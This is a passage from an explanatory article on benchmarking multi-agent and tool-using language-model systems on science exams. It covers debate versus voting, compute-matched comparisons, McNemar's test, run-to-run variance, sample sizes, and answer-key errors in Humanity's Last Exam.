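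One of the nine, *Debate or Vote* (2025), compared single answers, debate and voting across 14 pairs of models and exams. On average, a single answer scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote of five 74.7%. The vote used the debaters' own first-round answers, so it required less computation than the debate. The paper's mathematical explanation is that if agents update their beliefs by counting the answers they see, their average accuracy is as likely to fall as to rise during the debate, and its expected value stays the same. Real agents can also judge the arguments they read, so this explains why debate may fail but doesn't prove that it must.

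Two 2026 studies of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, reached different conclusions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on a sample of 1,000 questions. They estimated each method's computing time and allowed up to about 20 times that of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, and the best results were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a mixture of agents. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies read and combine those answers, and a last copy writes the final one. SciMaster's rewriters work in a similar way.

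Voting thus accounts for 4.4 of the 7.1 points that the mixture of agents gained. The other 2.7 points suggest that cooperation helps, but they amount to 27 questions. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting using the same questions they report results for. Because a mixture of agents has two settings to vary and voting has only one, the mixture had more chances to score well by chance.

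Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions and found no benefit from cooperation. Debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens, while a vote of 16 samples scored about 58% using 13,982. A mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8). The small model may have been bad at judging and combining other answers. Debate also produced false confidence. All five agents agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

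The evidence closest to chemistry and biology exams comes from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. They tested three inexpensive models (Grok-4.1 in non-reasoning mode, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-small-3.2) on 100 questions from GPQA Diamond. Their method uses a small trained program to choose which earlier answers each agent reads. The table gives average scores, and costs as a percentage of a full three-round debate's.

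| System | Cost | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, one answer | 13.5 | 57.3 |
| One vote from each of the three models | 24.7 | 58.7 |
| Grok revising its own answer (IoE) | 32.8 | 65.8 |
| Grok revising its own answer (Reflexion) | 53.3 | 66.8 |
| Many votes from all three models | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Many votes from Grok | 91.4 | 63.3 |
| Debate with selected answers | 97.6 | 68.7 |
| Full debate | 100.0 | 67.5 |

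Both kinds of debate beat voting here. Ye and colleagues say this "vindicates" multi-agent debate, but Grok came within two or three questions of their best result by revising its own answers, at a third to a half of the cost. The comparison with voting isn't entirely equal either, because they trained their program on 98 other GPQA questions and validated it on 50 more, while voting needs no training and got no comparable tuning. On MMLU-Pro, their method scored 66.3% and the best vote scored 66.2%.

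The usefulness of self-revision also varies between studies. It lowered Llama's score in Wunderlich and colleagues' test, but *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that it matched or beat debate with all three models on a hard subset of MMLU. A fair test of cooperating agents should therefore compare them with both a vote and a single agent that revises its own work.

### Why dividing the work can help or hurt

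Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from cooperation. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Since the messages contain nothing about Y that wasn't already in C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models are not ideal readers. They can overlook a fact in a long text, and a second agent may notice it. The argument also doesn't apply when agents have different information, for instance because each one has searched for different papers.

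Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, with four models and no tools. They gave a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for three of them. In the sequential design, each agent solves one step and passes on the result.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential agents | Debate |
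|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent led at every token limit except the lowest, which is too small for any of the systems to reason much. Systems under the same limit still used different numbers of tokens. On questions that both systems got wrong at the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 274 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 542 in the sequential system. The sequential system therefore lost despite doing more visible reasoning. It won when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, which suggests that dividing the work helps when the material is hard to read reliably.

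*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of agents that use tools. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and workflow on six kinds of practical task, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering, keeping the tools and prompts the same. Compared with a single agent, multi-agent systems ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on a planning game. These are relative changes, so an increase from 20% to 36% would count as 80%. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

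Eigen-1's much larger gain on HLE than on SuperGPQA fits this pattern. However, Kim and colleagues did not test science exams, and less room for improvement on SuperGPQA would produce much the same result.

Their budgets were also less equal than they might seem. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the budgets matched in maximum iterations and average reasoning tokens, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centrally coordinated system 27.7. The choice of measure also matters in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), where debating agents wrote about as many tokens as a vote of nine samples but used 3.4 times as many in total because they kept rereading the discussion. Debate scored 6.6 points higher than a single answer on MMLU but had no clear advantage over the vote.

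Voting is sometimes the weaker baseline. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of diagnosis from clinical notes, repeated sampling with the same prompt used about ten times as many tokens as a single agent and barely improved the results. Panels of agents with different roles did clearly better with a similar number of tokens. If a model keeps making the same mistake on a prompt, changing the prompt may help more than sampling again.

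### Accuracy against cost

Comparing methods at one budget can mislead, because the best method may change as the budget grows. Researchers can instead plot accuracy against cost and draw a curve, called the Pareto frontier, through the systems that no cheaper system matches or beats. In Ye and colleagues' GPQA results, the frontier is steep at first and then almost flat. Going from one Grok answer to a self-revised answer adds 8.5 points for about 19 units of cost, while going from there to the best debate adds 2.9 points for another 65 units.

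A user can also reach any point on the straight line between two systems on the plot by randomly splitting the questions between them in the right proportion. A new workflow should therefore beat that line, not just the nearest system.

The curve also depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or dollars. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks by tokens, but for only one by dollars. Token counts are more useful for studying how a workflow works, since prices change, but a buyer needs the current price.

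Spending more does not guarantee a better score. According to TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*, one agent scored 40% on a web-browsing test for $1,577, while another on the same leaderboard scored 42% for $171. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in 21 of 36 runs.

### When extra effort is a fair advantage

A chemist who wants the best answer may not care whether it came from a tool, a debate or a tenth attempt. For that chemist, limiting an agent to a plain model's budget makes little sense. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* attributes the success of multi-agent systems mostly to their ability to use enough tokens to solve hard questions. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

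Turning extra computation into correct answers is also an achievement. In Wunderlich and colleagues' test, voting levelled off at around ten samples, while the mixture of agents was still improving at the largest budget tested. A plain model may have no good way to use another 100,000 tokens, so a workflow that does is worth having if the answer matters enough. But this is a reason to compare the agent with the best alternative use of the same money, rather than with one quick answer.

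The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Which system gives the best answers for the money? | All available systems at their current prices |
| Does cooperation between agents help? | The same model voting, or revising its own work, at equal cost |
| Do the tools help? | The same workflow with its tools disabled |
| What could a determined user get from the model? | The best score that plausible effort can reach |

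The last question matters most for hazard testing. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends measuring the capability that someone could plausibly reach by improving a model after training, because people who misuse a model may also improve its prompts and tools. This is a good reason to give the agent many attempts and a large budget. But to find out how much of the danger comes from the tools, an evaluator would have to make the same effort with the model alone.

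## Answers gained, answers lost and the margin of error

An agent that scores 10 points higher than its base model may have corrected 10 answers in every 100 and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. The two scores look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers give both systems the same questions and sort the results into four groups. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example with 20 tasks, which a plain model and an improved system both attempted:

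| | Improved system right | Improved system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model right | 7 (both right) | 1 (lost) |
| Plain model wrong | 8 (gained) | 4 (both wrong) |

The plain model got eight tasks right and the improved system got 15. The seven that both got right count towards both scores and cancel out, so

gain = (gained − lost) / total = (8 − 1) / 20 = 35 percentage points

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. It uses only the nine tasks on which the systems differed. If the systems were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the chance of eight or more gains is the same as that of eight or more heads in nine coin tosses, 10/512. The test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 20/512, or 3.9%. By convention, a result is statistically significant if this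 figure, the p-value, is below 5%, so the improvement is narrowly significant.

For larger counts, there is a convenient approximation:

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard way to compare the accuracy of two systems on the same items. A test statistic above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5%. The test requires the numbers of answers gained and lost, but most of the agent studies so far give only the two scores.

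### A geochemistry exam that needs a simulator

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, from July 2026, does give the counts of answers gained and lost. The exam has 200 four-option questions about 21 simulated set-ups. A typical question describes a set-up, such as sulfuric acid added to pure water, and asks for a quantity, such as the pH after the first step. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a rough estimate is little help.

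The agent could write, read and list files and run PHREEQC. It had 24 steps to write the letter of its answer to a file. PHREEQC's reports can exceed 800,000 characters, and the researchers tried two ways of giving them to the agent. In the "index" format, the agent received a list of the report's sections and chose which ones to open. In the "full report" format, the program pasted the report into the model's input and cut the middle out of any report longer than 100,000 characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

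| Model | Letter only, no tools | Step by step, no tools | Tools, index | Tools, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

Always answering A would score 31.5%, and no model did much better without the simulator. Written reasoning changed scores by −4 to +8 points. Tools doubled Opus's score and nearly doubled those of Sonnet and GPT-5.4.

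Gemini's score fell to 23.5% mostly because it failed to give readable answers, rather than because it got the chemistry wrong. With the index, it reached the 24-step limit without answering on 117 of the 200 questions, and another 32 of its answers were unreadable. It got 47 of its 50 readable answers (94%) right. The index made it open files a median of nine times per question, compared with twice when it had the full report, and those extra steps used up the limit. A higher limit might have raised the score considerably, though probably not to 94%, since the questions it finished in time may have been easier.

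### Which answers the agents lost

The paper compares each agent's answers with the letters the same model chose without tools. Under the index format, Opus gained 97 answers and lost 14, a net gain of 83 out of 200, or 41.5 percentage points. GPT-5.1 gained 62 and lost 32, a net gain of 15 points. Even GPT-5.1's smaller gain is clearly significant under McNemar's test, with a χ² of 30²/94, or about 9.6.

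The researchers attribute the losses to the tools. For the weaker GPT models, they write that tool use is "converting capability the model already had into errors". If so, an agent should do worse on the questions its model got right unaided than on the others. The last two columns of the table test this. The percentages for the first group come from the paper, and those for the second are calculated from its published counts.

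| Model | Both right | Gained | Lost | Both wrong | Solved with tools, if right unaided | Solved with tools, if wrong unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 97 | 14 | 19 | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 104 | 10 | 22 | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 110 | 19 | 36 | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 77 | 24 | 68 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 62 | 32 | 60 | 59.0% | 50.8% |

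Opus with tools did about equally well on the questions it had got right unaided (70 of 84, or 83.3%) and the ones it had got wrong (97 of 116, or 83.6%). Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did slightly better on the questions they had already got right, but GPT-5.4 did worse. It lost 19 of those answers, while its success rate on the other questions would predict a loss of about 13. A gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in six, so it is weak evidence that tools harmed GPT-5.4 in particular.

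Many of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows K of the 200 answers and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of success. Its number of correct answers is then

K + (200 − K) / 4

Opus answered 84 questions correctly, and its K is about 45, so about 39 of those answers were luck. GPT-5.4 answered 54 correctly, and its K is about 5, so nearly all of them were luck. An agent that runs the simulation and gets wrong a question it had previously answered correctly by luck has not lost any knowledge.

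The letters the models chose also suggest guessing. Without tools, GPT-5.2 answered B 101 times, although B is correct for only 47 questions. Choosing B that often gets many of those 47 questions right by chance, and 14 of the 24 answers GPT-5.2 lost were on those questions.

The tools may still have turned some right answers into wrong ones. A model that really knows an answer should do better than average on that question with tools, so there could be a few real losses even when the success rates are equal. Researchers could look for them by asking the unaided model each question several times and counting losses only on questions it gets right every time.

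Some answers also change because the agent is inconsistent. The researchers ran GPT-5.1 with tools four times. It got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 varied. Based on the published distribution, two runs of this agent would differ on about 65 questions, with roughly 32 answers gained and 32 lost, even though the system had not changed. GPT-5.1 also lost 32 answers in the comparison with its unaided letters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise compares a model with itself to check that a method finds no effect where none exists.

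*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of Llama and Qwen on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten answers to each question from each version. A comparison using only one answer per question missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and it flagged a change on 25% of those where there was none. Many of the random changes cancel out in the total, so a net gain can be reliable even when the list of gained and lost questions is not.

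### Verified questions and a real loss

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the exam's developers, later reran all 200 questions in PHREEQC and could verify the answers to 158 (*Same Simulation, Different Evidence*). They kept a question only if the simulator's value was stable and matched the official answer and no other option. Of the 42 questions they dropped, only one simply had the wrong letter marked as correct. Another 17 had unstable values, often because a small change to the simulator's numerical settings altered the digit that separates the options. Nine more lacked units in the description of the set-up, and three lacked the sentence that asks the question.

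Without the 42 questions, Sonnet's score with the index rose from 84.0% to 91.8% and GPT-5.1's from 54.0% to 57.0%. Sonnet had answered 145 of the 158 verified questions correctly but only 23 of the other 42, so some of its apparent errors were probably due to mistakes in the exam. The models' ranking stayed much the same, and tools still produced large gains.

The verified questions also showed one way that tool use does lead to wrong answers. On the sulfuric acid question, GPT-5.1's simulation gave the correct pH, 2.751, in its report. The agent had also set PHREEQC to write the pH to a separate file, where it appeared as 2.75065. The agent read only that file, truncated the number instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750.

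With the index, the three GPT models left the report unopened in 42–60% of their runs. When a number from the simulation matched the right option if rounded but a wrong one if truncated, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 cases and Sonnet in one. Telling the models to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report did. They then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. GPT-5.4's score rose from 73.4% to 81.6%.

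This explains part of the gap between the two output formats for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the earlier paper attributed to the models' difficulty navigating the report. It also shows that an answer can be "lost" in two senses. The agent may miss a question that the model answered correctly unaided, or it may compute the correct number and then truncate it, which can happen whether or not the model had chosen the right letter unaided.

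Zhang and colleagues pooled several runs to estimate how much the index format changed each model's score compared with the full report. GPT-5.1's score changed by −11.3 points, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from −18.0 to −4.9. GPT-5.2's changed by −7.9 points, with an interval from −14.9 to −0.9. That interval excludes zero, but Zhang and colleagues tested five models, which raised the chance that at least one result would appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, GPT-5.2's result was no longer significant.

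A tighter experiment reused GPT-5.2's logged runs on 131 questions with numerical answers. Each run was stopped after its first successful simulation, then continued from that point three times with the full report and three times with the index. The model answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report and 243 of 393 with the index, a drop of 9.4 percentage points (interval 4.6 to 14.5). Both versions started from the same simulation, so differences between simulations no longer added noise to the comparison.

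### Margins of error on small exams

If each question is an independent draw from a large pool of similar questions, a score p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. Eigen-1's 48.3% on 149 questions has a standard error of 4.1 points and a margin of about 8, so its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

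The margins of error of two separate scores are a poor guide to the difference between them. SciMaster's 34.9% has a range of about 27% to 43%, which overlaps with Eigen-1's. But both systems answered the same 149 questions, and Eigen-1 got 72 right to SciMaster's 52. That 20-question lead is statistically significant under McNemar's test as long as the two systems had at least ten correct answers in common. Two unrelated systems with these scores would share about 25 by chance, so the lead is probably real. The evidence for a gain over DeepSeek alone is stronger. Even if Eigen-1 had missed all 20 questions that DeepSeek got right, its 72 correct answers would all be gains, and χ² would be about 29.

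In Eigen-1's ablations, removing refinement lowered the score by about five questions. A net change of five can't pass McNemar's test on a single pair of runs, because even five answers lost and none gained gives a p-value of 6.3%. Removing the scoring loop lowered the score by about seven questions, which is enough only if no more than nine answers changed in total, and that is unlikely when five proposers write new solutions in every run. The margin of error may be somewhat smaller if the scores are averages over several runs. Tang and colleagues don't explain why most of their ablation scores, such as 43.7%, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 149. The 16-point increase from the paper collection, about 24 questions, would pass unless nearly every answer had changed.

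ChemToolAgent's losses on GPQA were measured on only 93 questions. In a single pair of runs, a net loss of six answers would be statistically significant only if the tools had corrected no wrong answers. Averaging the scores over three runs helps, and the loss appeared with both base models. But both models answered the same 93 questions, so an unlucky selection of questions would have affected both.

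The geochemistry study compared its own workflow, which used the index, with two commercial coding agents on a random sample of only 50 exam questions. With Sonnet, the study's workflow scored 80% and Claude Code 60%. With GPT-5.4, it scored 72% and OpenAI's Codex 86%. Codex's lead is seven questions, so it is again significant only if the two programs' results differed on at most nine questions. Codex also ran with a specified reasoning setting, which the study's workflow lacked, so even a significant lead wouldn't show which program was better.

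The formula for the standard error understates the uncertainty when questions come in groups. On one geochemistry set-up with ten questions, Opus got all ten right and Sonnet got four. An agent that misunderstands a set-up can miss several questions at once, so ten questions about one set-up carry less information than ten separate ones. If the 200 questions are treated as independent, GPT-5.2's score of 54.0% has a range of about 47% to 61%. The researchers instead averaged its scores by set-up and resampled whole set-ups, which gave a range of 41.7% to 60.3%, about a third wider. The effect can be much larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

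### New questions and repeated runs

Two kinds of chance affect an exam score. The exam could have contained different questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the total as

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from repeated answers

Repeating the exam reduces only the variance that comes from a system answering the same question differently each time. A system could give identical answers in every run and still lead only because the questions chosen happened to suit it.

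*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of an exam from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. A developer can ignore the choice of questions when claiming only that an agent did better on these particular 149, but the choice matters to a chemist who has a new question. In an analysis of GPQA Diamond described in NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly on the exam itself but not on the wider set.

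For agents, the variation between runs can be as large as the gains that developers report. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Part of the variation comes from randomness in how the model generates text. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies further sources, namely time-outs, retries and outside services that behave differently from one run to the next. A base model that answers from memory avoids most of these further sources.

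Scores vary much more from run to run for some agents than for others. In four runs of the geochemistry exam with the index, GPT-5.1 scored 54.0%, 49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0%, while Sonnet stayed between 83.5% and 84.5%. With only one run, GPT-5.1's measured gain over the letter-only baseline could have been from 9 to 16.5 points.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it varies its words, doesn't work well as a way to remove the randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against it because it can change the model's average score and can move the uncertainty elsewhere without removing it. For example, a model that would get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may now always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary, but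 its score depends more heavily on which questions the exam contains.

Repeating each question and averaging the results works better. Miller calculates the effect for an exam of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, under plausible assumptions about how much difficulty varies. With one answer per question from each model, the smallest difference the exam can reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, unlimited repeats would only lower it to about 6.6 points, because the exam would still have only 198 questions.

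Wang's measurements suggest that averaging often helps more than this. When he compared models on the same questions, he typically found more variance from repeated answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to pass a significance test that compares only their totals. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. HumanEval's answers are all short programs, so the figures could be quite different for a chemistry agent with web access.

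### How many questions a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate before an experiment whether an exam is large enough. They need the size of the gain they hope to detect, g, and the share of answers likely to change in either direction, d. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% threshold, with one answer per question from each system, the number of questions is about

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

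The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. If a quarter of the answers change, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 780 questions and detecting a 10-point gain about 190. Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) rearranges a slightly simpler version of the formula to find the smallest gain an existing test can detect. In its example, two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, and the smallest detectable gain was 8.3 points. The next table gives the smallest detectable gain for the exams in the earlier sections, calculated with the formula above and rounded to whole points.

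| Exam | Questions | Smallest gain if 10% of answers change | Smallest gain if 25% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 93 | 9 | 14 |
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 149 | 7 | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6 | 10 |
| GPQA | 448 | 4 | 7 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 2 | 3 |

The 25% column is probably more realistic for agents, and even it may be too optimistic. Two runs of GPT-5.1 on the geochemistry exam would differ on about a third of the questions, so a developer who changed one component of that agent would have to separate the effect of the change from this variation between runs. Averaging several runs would help. So would fixing part of the run in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did when they restarted GPT-5.2 from the same simulations.

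A small exam can also exaggerate the gains it does detect. Suppose a new component really adds 3 points, and a quarter of the answers on HLE Bio/Chem Gold change between runs. The measured gain will be statistically significant only if chance raises it to about 8 points or more. If developers test several components and publish only the statistically significant gains, those gains will tend to be too large, and researchers who repeat the tests should expect smaller ones.

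## Wrong answer keys, selected questions and automatic marking

More questions and more runs reduce the role of chance in a measured gain, but they don't correct errors in the answer key. In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, reported that 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. It had noticed errors in the questions after running its own agent on them.

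### The audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse asked biology and chemistry experts to evaluate the official answers and accompanying explanations. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis.

One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element. Only five atoms of it have ever existed, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Papers on the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. An agent that relied on those papers would name a different gas and lose the mark.

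FutureHouse reports a margin of 3.7 points as a 95% interval. By the standard formula, a margin that small would require about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. A sample of about 150 would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so FutureHouse may have reported the standard error instead. If so, the 95% range would be about 22% to 36%.

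*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the HLE organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, conducted in response, which found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method and result. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements, and chance could explain the rest.

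The rule matters because experts make mistakes. Suppose three experts review each question, and each independently objects to 5% of the sound answers. About 14% of the sound answers will then draw an objection from at least one expert, but fewer than 1% will draw objections from a majority. The organisers report several cases in which one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. However, discussion can also make the estimate too low. In their earlier audits of the whole exam, which gave a disagreement rate of 15.4%, the organisers passed each objection between themselves, the auditor and the question's author until everyone agreed. A persuasive author could have talked an auditor out of a valid objection.

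Some disputes depend on how one reads the question. One question asks what researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the official answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this, and a study of the stomachs of snakeflies and related insects found aphids and occasionally pollen. But three of the other foods on the list come from species native to New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live. According to the organisers, some multiple-choice questions only ask for the most plausible option, and nectar is defensible by that standard. They also say some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which published papers may not confirm.

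### Checking all 2,500 questions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times to find disagreements with the answer key. In-house experts at Alibaba then decided which questions were sound. When a question looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose the final version.

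They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The revised and unsettled questions make up about three-quarters of the total, but not all of their keys were wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the unsettled answers may be right. The table shows what the experts found in the biology and chemistry questions that did not pass the first check, as percentages of those questions.

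| | Biology and medicine | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Question is sound | Over 92 | 73.3 |
| Answer is right | 58.6 | 67.3 |
| Answer is wrong | 38.2 | – |
| Explanation is faulty | 66.4 | 70.3 |

If biology questions failed the first check as often as questions in the whole exam (73%), then about 28% of all biology and medicine answers in HLE are wrong. That would be close to FutureHouse's estimate, but the failure rate in biology could be quite different.

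In biology, nearly all the faulty official answers were simply wrong. One question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asks where the damage is. The official answer was the reticular formation, but the nerve starts in the midbrain. In chemistry, the most common fault in the questions themselves was a notation error that changed the meaning. Another chemistry question gave molecular masses that could not add up, so no tool could have solved it as written. With the corrected values, three copies of a protein and three lipid molecules together weigh 101,553 daltons, and the lipid's mass of 1,501 daltons identifies it as cardiolipin.

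Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions with the original and the corrected keys. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of them. "Revised questions" are those with a change to the question or the answer, about a quarter of the total.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
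|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The corrections barely changed the ranking, but they did change some of the gaps between models. Gemini led DeepSeek by 15.5 points with the original keys and by 11.8 with the corrected ones. On the revised questions alone, its lead fell from 11 points to 1.5. The faulty questions evidently favoured some models over others. Gemini may make more of the same mistakes as the question writers, or it may have learned some of the original answers in training, since HLE was public before Gemini 3 came out. Some of the revisions only clarified a question, so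 a model could also have matched the original key by answering correctly.

The corrected keys may themselves be biased, because models helped to propose the corrections. Grok got 43% of the revised questions right but about 24% of the others, which could mean that the new answers lean towards answers that models tend to give. But the way the organisers selected HLE's questions could also produce this gap.

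### Filtering for questions that models get wrong

Before anyone could submit a question to HLE, the organisers' software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model's answer differed from the key, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model's answer matched it. An easy question with a wrong key was therefore about as likely to pass as a very hard question with a correct one.

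This can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempted submissions, or 3,500, had a wrong key and nearly all of these got through. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the human reviewers. Wrong keys would also explain why Grok did so much better on the revised questions, many of which may never have been hard.

The reviewers had limited means of catching these errors. According to the exam's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, they did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, which gave contributors a reason to look for questions that models would get wrong. FutureHouse blames this incentive for the trick questions it found. After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors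 and corrected or removed some of the faulty questions.

The filter also affects comparisons between models, even when every answer key is right. Suppose two models each answer half of all submitted questions correctly, but not the same half. If the organisers remove every question the first model got right, it will score close to zero on the finished exam, while the second may still score 50%. The effect is smaller for real models because they share many weaknesses, but it still lowers the scores of the models used for filtering. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%.

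An agent built on GPT-4o would have an advantage over GPT-4o alone, because the exam consists of questions that GPT-4o had already failed. Just trying again would get some of them right. The gains from Eigen-1 and SciMaster don't have this particular problem, because their DeepSeek base models were not used to filter the questions. ChemToolAgent's exam doesn't have it either, because removing the questions that every model got right widened the gaps in scores without favouring either side.

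After releasing HLE, the organisers applied another filter to remove questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. They used versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models to find questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one, then checked these by hand to decide which to remove. Because a simple search helps on the removed questions, HLE probably understates how much a search engine would help on an ordinary exam. The effect on leading models may be small, since the organisers report that these models scored similarly before and after the removal.

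### What wrong keys do to a gain

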